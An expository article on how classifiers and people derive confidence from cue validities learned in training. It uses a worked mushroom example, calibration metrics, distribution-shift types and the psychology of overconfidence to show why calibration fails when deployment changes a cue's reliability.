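# Model confidence learned from training cues, and how its calibration fails when deployment changes them

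## Cues, confidence and calibration

A cue is an observable feature that a person or machine uses to infer something they cannot observe directly. The look of a wild mushroom is a cue to whether it is safe to eat, but how reliable that cue is depends on where the mushroom grows. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the California Poison Control System handled 39 suspected cases of poisoning by mushrooms that contain amatoxins, a group of toxins that attack the liver. Four patients died and three needed liver transplants. Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues (2026) report in *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* that many of the patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One of those who died, a 49-year-old man, had eaten mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico. According to Richmondside's local news story *immigrants more at risk for mushroom poisoning*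 (2026), public health experts favor the explanation that foragers from Mexico, Guatemala and elsewhere mistake the death cap for an edible species commonly gathered in their home countries.

At home, the foragers were presumably right nearly every time they relied on the resemblance. In California, a deadly species looks the same. The mushrooms around them were different, but the cue stayed the same, and as far as anyone can tell, so did the way they read it. Nobody recorded how sure the patients were, though most people who eat a wild mushroom must think it safe.

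Machine learning models are open to the same kind of error. A classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, learns from labeled examples which features go with which answer, and it usually gives a probability with its answer. People use that probability to decide when to act on an answer and when to check it. Psychologists developed the theory of probabilistic mental models to explain where such confidence comes from in human judges. According to their theory, a judge learns how often a cue has led to the right answer and uses that frequency as confidence, so confidence reflects the environment in which the judge learned. How well does this account describe people and models? What happens to confidence when a cue that was reliable in training becomes less reliable, useless or misleading in deployment?

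### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) gave the standard description of judgment from uncertain cues, known as the lens model. In this model, a person judges a state of the world that they cannot see, called the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather or an applicant's future college grades. The judge can see cues that have some connection with the criterion, such as today's temperature or the applicant's high school grades and test scores, and combines them into a judgment. The cues act like a lens through which the judge views the criterion. Brunswik made this analogy quantitative, but Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the analogy itself to his colleague Fritz Heider, who had little interest in measurement.

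An early application shows what the model is for. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was .47. On its own that figure leaves open whether inkblot responses carry little information about IQ or whether the clinicians read them badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, draws the same distinction for language models as judges: poor judgments can come from a lack of valid cues, or from valid cues that the judge ignores or uses in the wrong way. (A formula known as the lens model equation separates such sources of error.)

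This section distinguishes three quantities. A cue's validity in the world is how strongly it is connected with the criterion. Its learned validity is the judge's estimate of that strength from experience, which can be outdated or wrong. Cue utilization is how strongly the judge's answer or confidence actually depends on the cue.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) pointed out that people may make little use of a cue with considerable validity, or rely on a cue more than its validity warrants, as he thought they probably do in many social stereotypes. A well-adjusted perceiver should rely on cues in the order of their validity. Brunswik gave preliminary figures from Stanford Seidner for judging distance in magazine pictures. An object's height in the picture correlated about .6 with its real distance, the number of things between two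 objects about .4 with the difference in their depth, and brightness about .2 with distance. A viewer who relied mostly on brightness would be using the cues in the wrong order. Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, and Brunswik expected the numbers to change.

A model can identify which cue is more valid without letting that affect its choice at all. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 language models scenarios in which two sources disagree and each has a record of past accuracy. In separate requests, they asked a model which source had the better record and which claim it would support. Then they swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time, and the swap moved its choices by 100 points. Because the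 scenarios supplied the track records, the experiment tests how much weight a model gives to a validity it can identify, not whether it learns validities correctly from training data.

A cue's validity also depends on the set of cases over which it is measured, called its reference class. In one study, Brunswik had an experimenter stop a university student at random moments of her day and measure whatever object she was attending to. One potential cue to an object's distance is the size of its image on the retina, which shrinks as the object recedes. Across all 93 situations, the correlation between image size and distance was only .08. When Brunswik excluded objects smaller than ten centimeters, leaving 59 situations, the correlation was −.34, meaning that larger images tended to go with nearer objects. The student and her surroundings were the same in both calculations. Small objects weaken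 the cue because people look at them from close up, so a small image can go with a short distance.

### Probability and correlation

Brunswik expressed validity as a correlation and called it "ecological validity". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, describe how the phrase has changed meaning, so that most psychologists now use it for the resemblance between an experiment and everyday life. Other researchers express a cue's validity as a conditional probability, the probability that the answer the cue points to is right, given the cue. From here on, validity means this probability unless the text specifies a correlation. Training validity is a cue's validity in the training environment, and deployment validity is its validity in the environment where people use the model.

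Validity converts directly to correlation when two answers are equally common and the cue is as reliable for one as for the other. A validity of v then corresponds to a correlation of 2v − 1, so validities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to correlations of 0.6, zero and −0.6. The negative correlation marks a misleading cue. This conversion does not hold when one answer is more common. Suppose that 90 percent of the mushrooms in a wood are edible, and that growing on the left side of the path has nothing to do with toxicity. A forager who takes growing on the left as a sign of edibility will still be right 90 percent of the time, so the cue has a validity of 0.9 but a correlation of zero. A validity therefore means little until one compares it with the base rate, the share of all cases that have that answer.

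### Calibration and resolution

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being correct. Calibration is how closely each level of confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are correct. A judge is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c, so that 80 percent of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are correct. Resolution, which many statisticians call discrimination, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds the share of correct answers.

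The usual summary of miscalibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Take an invented classifier that labels twenty mushrooms as edible or poisonous and expresses only three levels of confidence.

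| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.175. Mean confidence is 0.775 and the classifier is right on 14 of 20, or 0.70, so it is overconfident by 0.075 on average. The two numbers differ because the classifier is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the others, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

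ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a defect that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists among its limitations. If the first two rows form a single bin, with a mean confidence of 0.65 and a share correct of 0.70, the ECE for the same twenty answers falls to 0.125. With one bin for all twenty, it is 0.075.

A second defect is that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a forecaster can expect to optimize only by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is one. For confidence in a single answer it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Murphy's work of 1973 with dividing the score into parts, which one can write as

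Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is 0.0325 for the table above. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each row's share correct and the overall 0.70, which is 0.005. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The Brier score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0325 − 0.005 + 0.21 = 0.2375. Resolution is small because high confidence from this classifier is almost no guide to whether the answer is right, and the least confident row has the highest share correct.

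A classifier can be well calibrated and still have no resolution. If it is right on 14 of 20 mushrooms and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, its ECE is zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which mushrooms to throw away. Suppose another classifier, also right on 14 of 20, gives 0.95 to each correct answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. Its resolution is 0.21, the maximum possible, since anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error. But its calibration is very poor. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the correct answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.29.

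The first of these situations arises in practice. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, examined seven image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, before and after recalibration by histogram binning. This method sorts a model's probabilities into bins and replaces them with the frequencies observed in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas had found that one variant, which treats each category separately and skips the usual step of making the probabilities sum to one, gave the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. Resin confirmed that the error was low. On average, the miscalibration part of the Brier score, taken over all the categories and multiplied by 100, fell from 0.039 to 0.003. But resolution fell from 0.702 to 0.128, and the share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent, which calibration error alone would not have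 shown.

### Three kinds of shift

Machine learning researchers describe a change of environment by how it affects the distribution of inputs, x, and labels, y. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Dark pictures become common, but the correct label for a dark picture of a cyclist is still "cyclist".

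In label shift, the labels change in frequency while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. In winter, for example, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends treating diagnosis as label shift because diseases cause symptoms. When inputs cause labels, a change in label frequency is better described as covariate shift. Today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats a change in the frequency of rain as covariate shift and calls label shift "incoherent" in that setting.

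A validity shift is a difference between a cue's training validity and its deployment validity. For example, a light in a neighbor's window is a good sign that someone is home until the neighbor buys a timer. If the timer runs every evening, the light becomes useless as a cue, but if the neighbor sets it only when going away, the light becomes misleading.

Validity shift concerns a single cue and the other two concern the whole distribution, so they can occur together. Suppose that 80 percent of patients with flu have a fever and 10 percent of other patients do. When 30 percent of patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is 0.77. When 5 percent have flu, it is 0.30. The fever rates in the two groups have not changed, so this is a pure label shift, but the validity of fever as a sign of flu has dropped by more than half.

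Covariate shift can also change how reliable a cue is when taken by itself. For Brunswik's student, an object's real size and image size together determined its distance by the laws of optics, which held equally for large and small objects. Leaving out the small objects changed only the mix of inputs, but it turned image size from a nearly worthless cue to distance into a modest one. When p(y | x) itself changes, researchers call this concept shift. A forager who judges by appearance alone faces it in the California woods.

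## A two-cue classifier whose calibration fails when one cue changes

A classifier's training objective determines which probabilities it should arrive at, so we can calculate how its training turns into confidence, which nobody can do for a forager's experience. Most neural network classifiers learn by minimizing log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.303 if it was 0.1.

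### Why log loss produces label frequencies

Take all the training cases that share the same cues, and let p be the share of them with a given label, such as "poisonous". If the model gives that label a probability of q, its average loss on these cases is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of this function is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss has a single minimum, at q = p. A model that can choose q separately for every combination of cues minimizes total loss by setting each q to that combination's p. Its probabilities then equal the label frequencies in the training environment, so it is calibrated there.

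Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved this for log loss and squared error, then tested it on simulated problems with known true probabilities. The outputs of networks with 24 hidden units and 4,000 training examples per class closely matched those probabilities. The estimates were worse with less training data or only 12 or 4 hidden units. Even the good networks were least accurate on inputs that were rare in training, because errors on them add little to the total loss.

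A model must also be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a simple case where logistic regression is not flexible enough. The inputs of one class are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and those of the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the right probability is 0.5. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises across that range and is wrong nearly everywhere in it. Błasiok and colleagues also explain why an earlier generation of image networks was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets perfectly, so minimizing the loss on the training examples was very different from minimizing it on new ones.

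Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that, under conditions they consider reasonable, a model's departure from calibration within a group is bounded by how far its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable, so a small excess loss allows only limited miscalibration. The bound applies only to the environment where the loss is measured.

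### Two cues in the training wood

Suppose that half of the mushrooms in an invented wood are poisonous, and that a classifier identifies them using two cues, stem and cap color. The stem indicates the correct label for 75 percent of mushrooms, in this wood and in every other. Cap color indicates the correct label for 90 percent of mushrooms in this wood, but it is a shortcut cue, one that predicts the label in training through an association that need not hold elsewhere. Each cue is as reliable for poisonous mushrooms as for edible ones. The cues are also independent given the label, so among poisonous mushrooms, or among edible ones, the stem gives no information about cap color.

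The probabilities are easiest to calculate using odds. A validity of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and a validity of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. With equal base rates and independent cues, the odds multiply when the cues agree, giving 27 to 1, or a probability of 27/28 (about 0.964). When the cues disagree, dividing the larger odds by the smaller gives 3 to 1 in favor of the answer indicated by color, or a probability of 0.75. The cues agree for 70 percent of mushrooms, because both are right for 67.5 percent (0.75 × 0.90) and both are wrong for 2.5 percent (0.25 × 0.10).

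A classifier that minimizes log loss therefore always gives the answer that cap color points to. Its confidence is 0.964 when the stem agrees and 0.75 when it does not. Mean confidence is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.90, which is also the share of answers that are correct, and the expected calibration error is zero. Logistic regression can represent this classifier because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. It gives the stem a weight of ln 3 and color a weight of ln 9, which is twice as large. These weights are the model's cue utilization, and each is the cue's learned validity expressed as log odds.

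Training on data from a single wood gave the model no reason to ignore color. The lowest achievable log loss is 0.277 with both cues and 0.562 with the stem alone, so ignoring color would about double the loss, and nothing in the data shows that color is the less trustworthy cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, which implies that relying on a spurious cue can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

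### The same classifier in two other woods

Now people take the classifier to a second wood, where cap color has nothing to do with toxicity, and to a third, where color points to the wrong answer 90 percent of the time. Half of the mushrooms are still poisonous in both, and the stem is as reliable as ever. Let v be the validity of color in the new wood. Because the classifier always gives the answer that color points to, its accuracy is simply v. The cues agree in 0.75v + 0.25(1 − v) = 0.25 + 0.5v of cases, so

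mean confidence = 0.964 × (0.25 + 0.5v) + 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.5v) ≈ 0.804 + 0.107v.

| Validity of color | Stem and color | Share of cases | Confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (training) | agree | 0.70 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| | disagree | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| | all | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.50 | agree | 0.50 | 0.964 | 0.750 | 0.214 |
| | disagree | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
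| | all | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| 0.10 | agree | 0.30 | 0.964 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| | disagree | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.036 | 0.714 |
| | all | 1.00 | 0.814 | 0.100 | 0.714 |

For every point that color's validity drops, accuracy falls by one point, but mean confidence falls by only about a tenth of a point. The classifier has a fixed confidence for each combination of cues, so a new wood can change only how often each combination occurs. When validity drops from 0.90 to 0.50, the cues go from agreeing to disagreeing on a fifth of all mushrooms. Confidence is 0.214 lower when they disagree, so the mean falls by only 0.043. The lowest possible mean confidence is 0.75, which occurs when the cues disagree on every mushroom.

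Calibration fails in the second wood, but resolution improves. The classifier is right on 75 percent of its more confident answers and 25 percent of its less confident ones, a wider gap than in training. Someone who checked only whether more confident answers were correct more often would find nothing wrong. The failure shows in the Brier score, which rises from 0.080 to 0.335, worse than the 0.25 from tossing a coin and reporting a confidence of 0.5.

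In all three woods, the cues disagree in three quarters of the classifier's errors, because it errs only when color is wrong, and the stem is then right three times out of four.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a feature that adds information about the label in training and none in deployment. Color meets this definition in the second wood but not in the third, where it is reversed and therefore still informative. A classifier that had learned the reversal would be right 90 percent of the time there.

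Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked out nearly the same case as an abstract version of Colored MNIST, a colored-digit test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). One cue is right 75 percent of the time in both training environments, while the other is right 90 percent of the time in one and 80 percent in the other. The predictions of a model trained on both environments, converted to probabilities, are 0.944 when the cues agree and 0.654 when they disagree. Multiplying and dividing the odds gives the same values if the second cue's validity is set to its average of 0.85. When Kamath and colleagues reversed the second cue so that it was right only 10 percent of the time, the model was wrong on 90 percent of cases. By the same arithmetic, its mean confidence would still be 0.74.

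A simpler judge, close to the one in the theory of probabilistic mental models, uses only the best cue, cap color, and always reports a confidence of 0.90. Because its confidence never varies, it has no resolution in any wood. The judge and the classifier give the same answer for every mushroom, so they are equally accurate in every wood. But the judge is overconfident by 0.40 in the second wood and 0.80 in the third, compared with 0.357 and 0.714 for the classifier. The classifier is slightly less overconfident because its confidence is lower when the stem disagrees with the cap, and such disagreements become more common in these woods.

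### When only the mix of cases changes

Moreo (2025) writes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is typically defined relative to one distribution, and that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. Does the two-cue classifier lose its calibration under every kind of shift?

Suppose foragers in the training wood stop asking about easy mushrooms, so the share of cases in which stem and color disagree rises from 30 to 70 percent. Because the foragers select only by stem and color, the share of poisonous mushrooms among those with any given stem and color stays the same, so this is pure covariate shift. Accuracy and mean confidence both fall to 0.30 × 0.964 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.814. The classifier makes more mistakes but is still perfectly calibrated.

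In the third wood, too, the cues disagree on 70 percent of mushrooms and mean confidence is 0.814. If the foragers bring equal numbers of mushrooms with each kind of disagreement, the inputs have the same distribution in both deployments, and so do the classifier's outputs. Yet the classifier is right 81 percent of the time in one deployment and 10 percent in the other. However much data we collected on inputs and confidence, we could not tell the two deployments apart without labels, or at least some knowledge of what had changed.

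The one-cue judge loses calibration when foragers bring the difficult mushrooms, because it still reports 0.90 although color is now right only 81.4 percent of the time. This illustrates a result in Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) that two environments related by covariate shift for a full set of cues may no longer be related that way once one cue is dropped. A classifier with both cues can also lose calibration under covariate shift if it is not optimal, since such a shift can hurt any suboptimal classifier, according to *Shift Happens* (2021). This could happen if the classifier, like Richard and Lippmann's networks, is least accurate on rare inputs and the shift makes those inputs common.

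Label shift is harder on the account. Let the share of poisonous mushrooms fall from 50 to 20 percent, while poisonous mushrooms look just as they did before and so do edible ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the necessary correction from Bayes' theorem. One multiplies the probability of each label by its new base rate divided by its old one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When both cues point to "poisonous", this gives

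0.964 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.386 for "poisonous" and 0.036 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.057 for "edible".

After rescaling, the probability of "poisonous" is 0.871, but the uncorrected classifier still gives 0.964. When both cues point to "edible", the correct confidence rises to 0.991. The correction can also reverse an answer. If color points to "poisonous" and the stem to "edible", the classifier answers "poisonous" with confidence 0.75, but only 43 percent of such mushrooms are now poisonous.

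Yet the usual calibration measure would miss these errors, because overconfidence in "poisonous" and underconfidence in "edible" cancel exactly. Across both answers, the classifier is still right on 96.4 percent of the mushrooms where its confidence is 0.964, and on 75 percent of those where it is 0.75. One has to check calibration separately for each answer to see the problem. Two inputs with the same confidence can therefore need different corrections, a possibility that Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Operational Calibration* (2019), raise for domain shift in general. Methods such as temperature scaling, which apply one rule to every confidence level, cannot make these different corrections.

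The account still holds, because the new base rate has changed the validity of both cues, just as a new base rate changed the validity of fever as a sign of flu. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a difference in calibration between environments is a warning sign that the model may rely on an unstable cue. For example, a score of 0.9 might correspond to an illness rate of 85 percent in one hospital and 95 percent in another. But a difference in base rates alone can produce such a gap. The paper's causal model excludes this explanation by assuming that the environment does not affect the label directly.

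One can treat the failure of color in the second wood as a base-rate problem. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) take this view of chest X-ray models that should detect a collapsed lung but rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Ordinary training calibrates a model separately to the disease rates among patients with and without a drain. On a test set where Kina and Petersen made the two rates equal, a model's predicted risk was too high for patients with a drain and too low for the others.

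Cap color works the same way. In the training wood, 90 percent of mushrooms with the "poisonous" color are poisonous, as are 10 percent of the rest. In the second wood, both figures are 50 percent. Correcting the base rate within each color group turns 0.964 into 0.75 and 0.75 into 0.25, which equal the shares correct in the table. But this correction requires knowing the new rate in each group. The overall share of poisonous mushrooms is 50 percent in both woods, so it can't be used to detect the change.

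### Predictions for real models

Real networks may weigh cues differently from this ideal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used datasets with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it (its "availability"). Networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive and, if it was available enough, even when it was less predictive. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. In synthetic images, enlarging one of two colored shapes had a similar effect on ResNet-18, a standard image network. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) adds that reliance on a cue may also depend on how reliable it was early in training. If so, two models could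 be trained on data with the same overall frequencies and still give a cue different weights.

Accuracy alone seldom shows whether a network relies on a cue more than its validity warrants. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found classifiers that were nearly always right on test cases where the shortcut agreed with the label and nearly always wrong where it conflicted. The ideal mushroom classifier shows the same pattern, because it is right exactly when color indicates the correct label. In training, the study's models often got even the conflicting cases right because they had overfitted to them, so training accuracy did not show how much they relied on the shortcut.

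If a model's confidence reflects training validities, it should hardly fall when a cue loses validity but the inputs look much the same. A steep fall would mean either that cue combinations that get low confidence had become much more common, or that the model was responding to something else in the inputs. The additional errors should be concentrated on inputs where the changed cue overrides the others. Confidence should also be too low when a cue becomes more valid. If color were always right, the classifier would be too, but its mean confidence would be only 0.911.

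Less obviously, the classifier becomes underconfident on average if the stem loses all its validity while color stays at 0.90. Accuracy remains 0.90 because the classifier's answers always follow color. But the cues now agree on only half of the mushrooms, so mean confidence drops to 0.857. The classifier is overconfident by 0.064 where the cues agree and underconfident by 0.15 where they disagree.

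## People's confidence on representative and misleading quiz questions

Researchers can choose what a classifier learns from, but not what a person learns from over a lifetime. Psychologists instead ask people about a part of the world they already know and compare their confidence with their accuracy. The usual method is a quiz in which each question has two possible answers. Participants pick one and state how likely it is to be right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty. By the 1980s, researchers using such quizzes had repeatedly found that people were overconfident. They had also found a hard-easy effect, meaning that overconfidence grows as the questions get harder, a pattern since found in language models too. Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

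Most explanations of overconfidence pointed to a fault in thinking, such as a habit of looking for reasons to support an answer already chosen. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed much of it to the quizzes. They argued that people's confidence is well calibrated to the world they learned from, but quiz writers pick questions that do not represent that world.

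### From a question to a level of confidence

The theory of probabilistic mental models covers quick, spontaneous judgments. In its standard example, West Germans judge which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn.

A person first tries direct recall. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and that Bonn has more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100 percent confidence. Memory sometimes fails, so some of these certain answers are wrong.

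If recall gives no answer, the person places the question in a reference class, such as all large German cities, and looks for a cue that goes with size in that class. One such cue is whether a city has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the national league of the 18 best teams. Its validity is

p(a is larger | a has a team and b does not; R),

where a and b are two cities from the reference class R. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated this for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988–89 and got 0.91. In 91 percent of the pairs in which only one city had a team, that city was the larger one.

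A cue helps only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team in the league, so the person moves on to the next most valid cue. State capitals tend to be large, as do cities with a one-letter license plate code, but neither cue distinguishes these two cities. The person may finally recall that Bonn was the national capital. This cue applies to very few pairs and is not especially valid, since Bonn, unlike London or Paris, was not its country's largest city.

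The person uses only the first cue that separates the two cities. They choose the city that the cue favors and report the cue's learned validity as their confidence, which would be about 91 percent for the soccer cue. If no cue separates the cities, they guess and report 50 percent. The one-cue judge of mushrooms always relied on cap color and so always reported 0.90. Here, the person uses different cues for different questions, so their confidence varies and can have resolution, even though they never combine cues.

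Confidence formed this way is calibrated if the learned validities match the true ones in the reference class and the questions are a representative sample of that class. Strictly, a weaker cue must also be as valid for the pairs that better cues leave undecided as it is overall, which the theory does not guarantee. For familiar subjects, Gigerenzer and colleagues assumed that learned validities are about right when averaged over a group of people. They called this assumption bold, but research suggesting that people keep track of frequencies with little effort gave it some support.

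They argued that quiz writers routinely fail to sample representatively. Quiz writers are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is. Suppose a quiz writer starts with 100 random pairs of German cities to which the soccer cue applies, and the cue gives the right answer for 91 of them. A writer who likes surprises keeps all nine exceptions and nine of the others. Someone who relies on the cue is then right half of the time but still reports 91 percent confidence, so overconfidence is 41 percentage points, although neither the cities nor the person's knowledge of them has changed.

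### Random cities and selected questions

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues needed questions that nobody had picked for interest or difficulty. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs. For comparison, they took 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first, from an earlier study. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets and estimated, after every 50 questions, how many they had got right. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used 210 pairs from a fresh sample of 21 cities.

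| Experiment and questions | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Own estimate of share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random city pairs | 71.7 | 70.8 | −0.9 | about 53 |
| 1, selected questions | 52.9 | 66.7 | 13.8 | about 51 |
| 2, random city pairs | 75.3 | 78.1 | 2.8 | 63.5 |
| 2, selected questions | 56.2 | 71.6 | 15.4 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 19 points lower on the selected questions than on the random pairs, but confidence was only four points lower. The mushroom classifier showed a similar pattern when cap color lost its validity. Half of the students had read a warning that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but it did not affect their confidence. Offering a prize for the best performance raised confidence by 3.6 points on average without raising accuracy, which the theory cannot explain.

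Calibration can be poor at some confidence levels even when the mean difference is near zero. When students said they were 100 percent sure about a random city pair, they were right 90.8 percent of the time, and at low confidence levels they were right more often than they said. On the selected questions, they were right only 72.4 percent of the time when they said they were 100 percent sure.

To test whether people know their limits better when the subject is cities, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, one for one. Confidence was too high by about as much on these city questions as on the general-knowledge questions, so the subject was not what mattered. But because this control selected questions by their difficulty, it cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty, and this problem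 became the center of the dispute.

The students' estimates of their total scores followed a different pattern from their confidence. On the selected questions, their estimates were off by only about one answer in 50. On the city pairs, they underestimated their scores by about nine in 50, and 71 of the 80 students guessed too low. According to the theory, people estimate their total score using a different reference class, earlier quizzes, in which many questions were tricky. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster who can be fairly sure of each guess and still expect to get many wrong, because a friend likes to pour untypical bottles.

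Interviews after the second experiment support this reading. Of the 97 students, 67 estimated that fewer than 100 percent of the answers they had rated "100 percent" certain were correct, although they had been instructed that the two figures should match. Most explained that they had felt certain of each answer but knew that some would turn out wrong, and could not tell which.

Some overconfidence on random pairs remained in the second experiment. It was 1.8 points (standard error 1.15) among students who used the usual 50 to 100 percent scale, and 3.7 points (standard error 1.23) among those whose scale started at zero. The second figure is probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 14 to 16 points on the selected questions.

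These experiments give more direct evidence for the effect of sampling than for the mechanism. Students named some of their cues in the interviews, but nobody measured how valid each student thought each cue was, or which cue led to which answer. The totals would look much the same if people combined several cues, as long as their confidence was about right on average.

### Is it only difficulty?

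In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky pointed out that the random city pairs were far easier than the selected questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain why overconfidence disappeared. They asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states, for example by population. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996) that confidence on the population questions averaged 75 percent and accuracy 68 percent. People were also overconfident on the other topics, and more so on the harder ones.

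Brenner and colleagues found the same pattern in about 25 data sets that Juslin, Olsson and Björkman had compiled, all based on random samples. Average confidence across the sets was well calibrated. But people were overconfident by an average of 7 points in the five sets with accuracy of 65 percent or less, and underconfident by 5 points in the four with accuracy above 78 percent. Brenner and colleagues concluded that random sampling was not enough to ensure good calibration, and they knew of no evidence that it reduced overconfidence other than by making the questions easier.

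Griffin and Tversky proposed that people focus on the strength of evidence, meaning how clearly it points one way, and pay too little attention to its weight, meaning how much evidence there is or how reliable it is. For example, a bag is equally likely to hold 60 percent or 40 percent red balls. One person draws three balls, putting each one back, and sees three reds. Another draws 17 in the same way and sees ten reds. Each extra red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 1.5. Both people have drawn three more red balls than other balls, so both should be 77 percent sure that the bag is mostly red. But three out of three looks much more convincing than ten out of 17, so a person who goes by the proportion will be too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second.

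In *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, Tversky (1990) says experiments with random samples found this pattern. In another study, people predicted moves in a game where each of two players can cooperate or compete. They were clearly overconfident about someone they had met only briefly, but slightly underconfident about themselves. In his final report to the same office, Tversky (1992) adds that the account can explain the effect of difficulty on overconfidence. On a hard question, people probably often form a clear impression from very little knowledge. If so, they misjudge the evidence itself, and a fairer choice of questions would not help.

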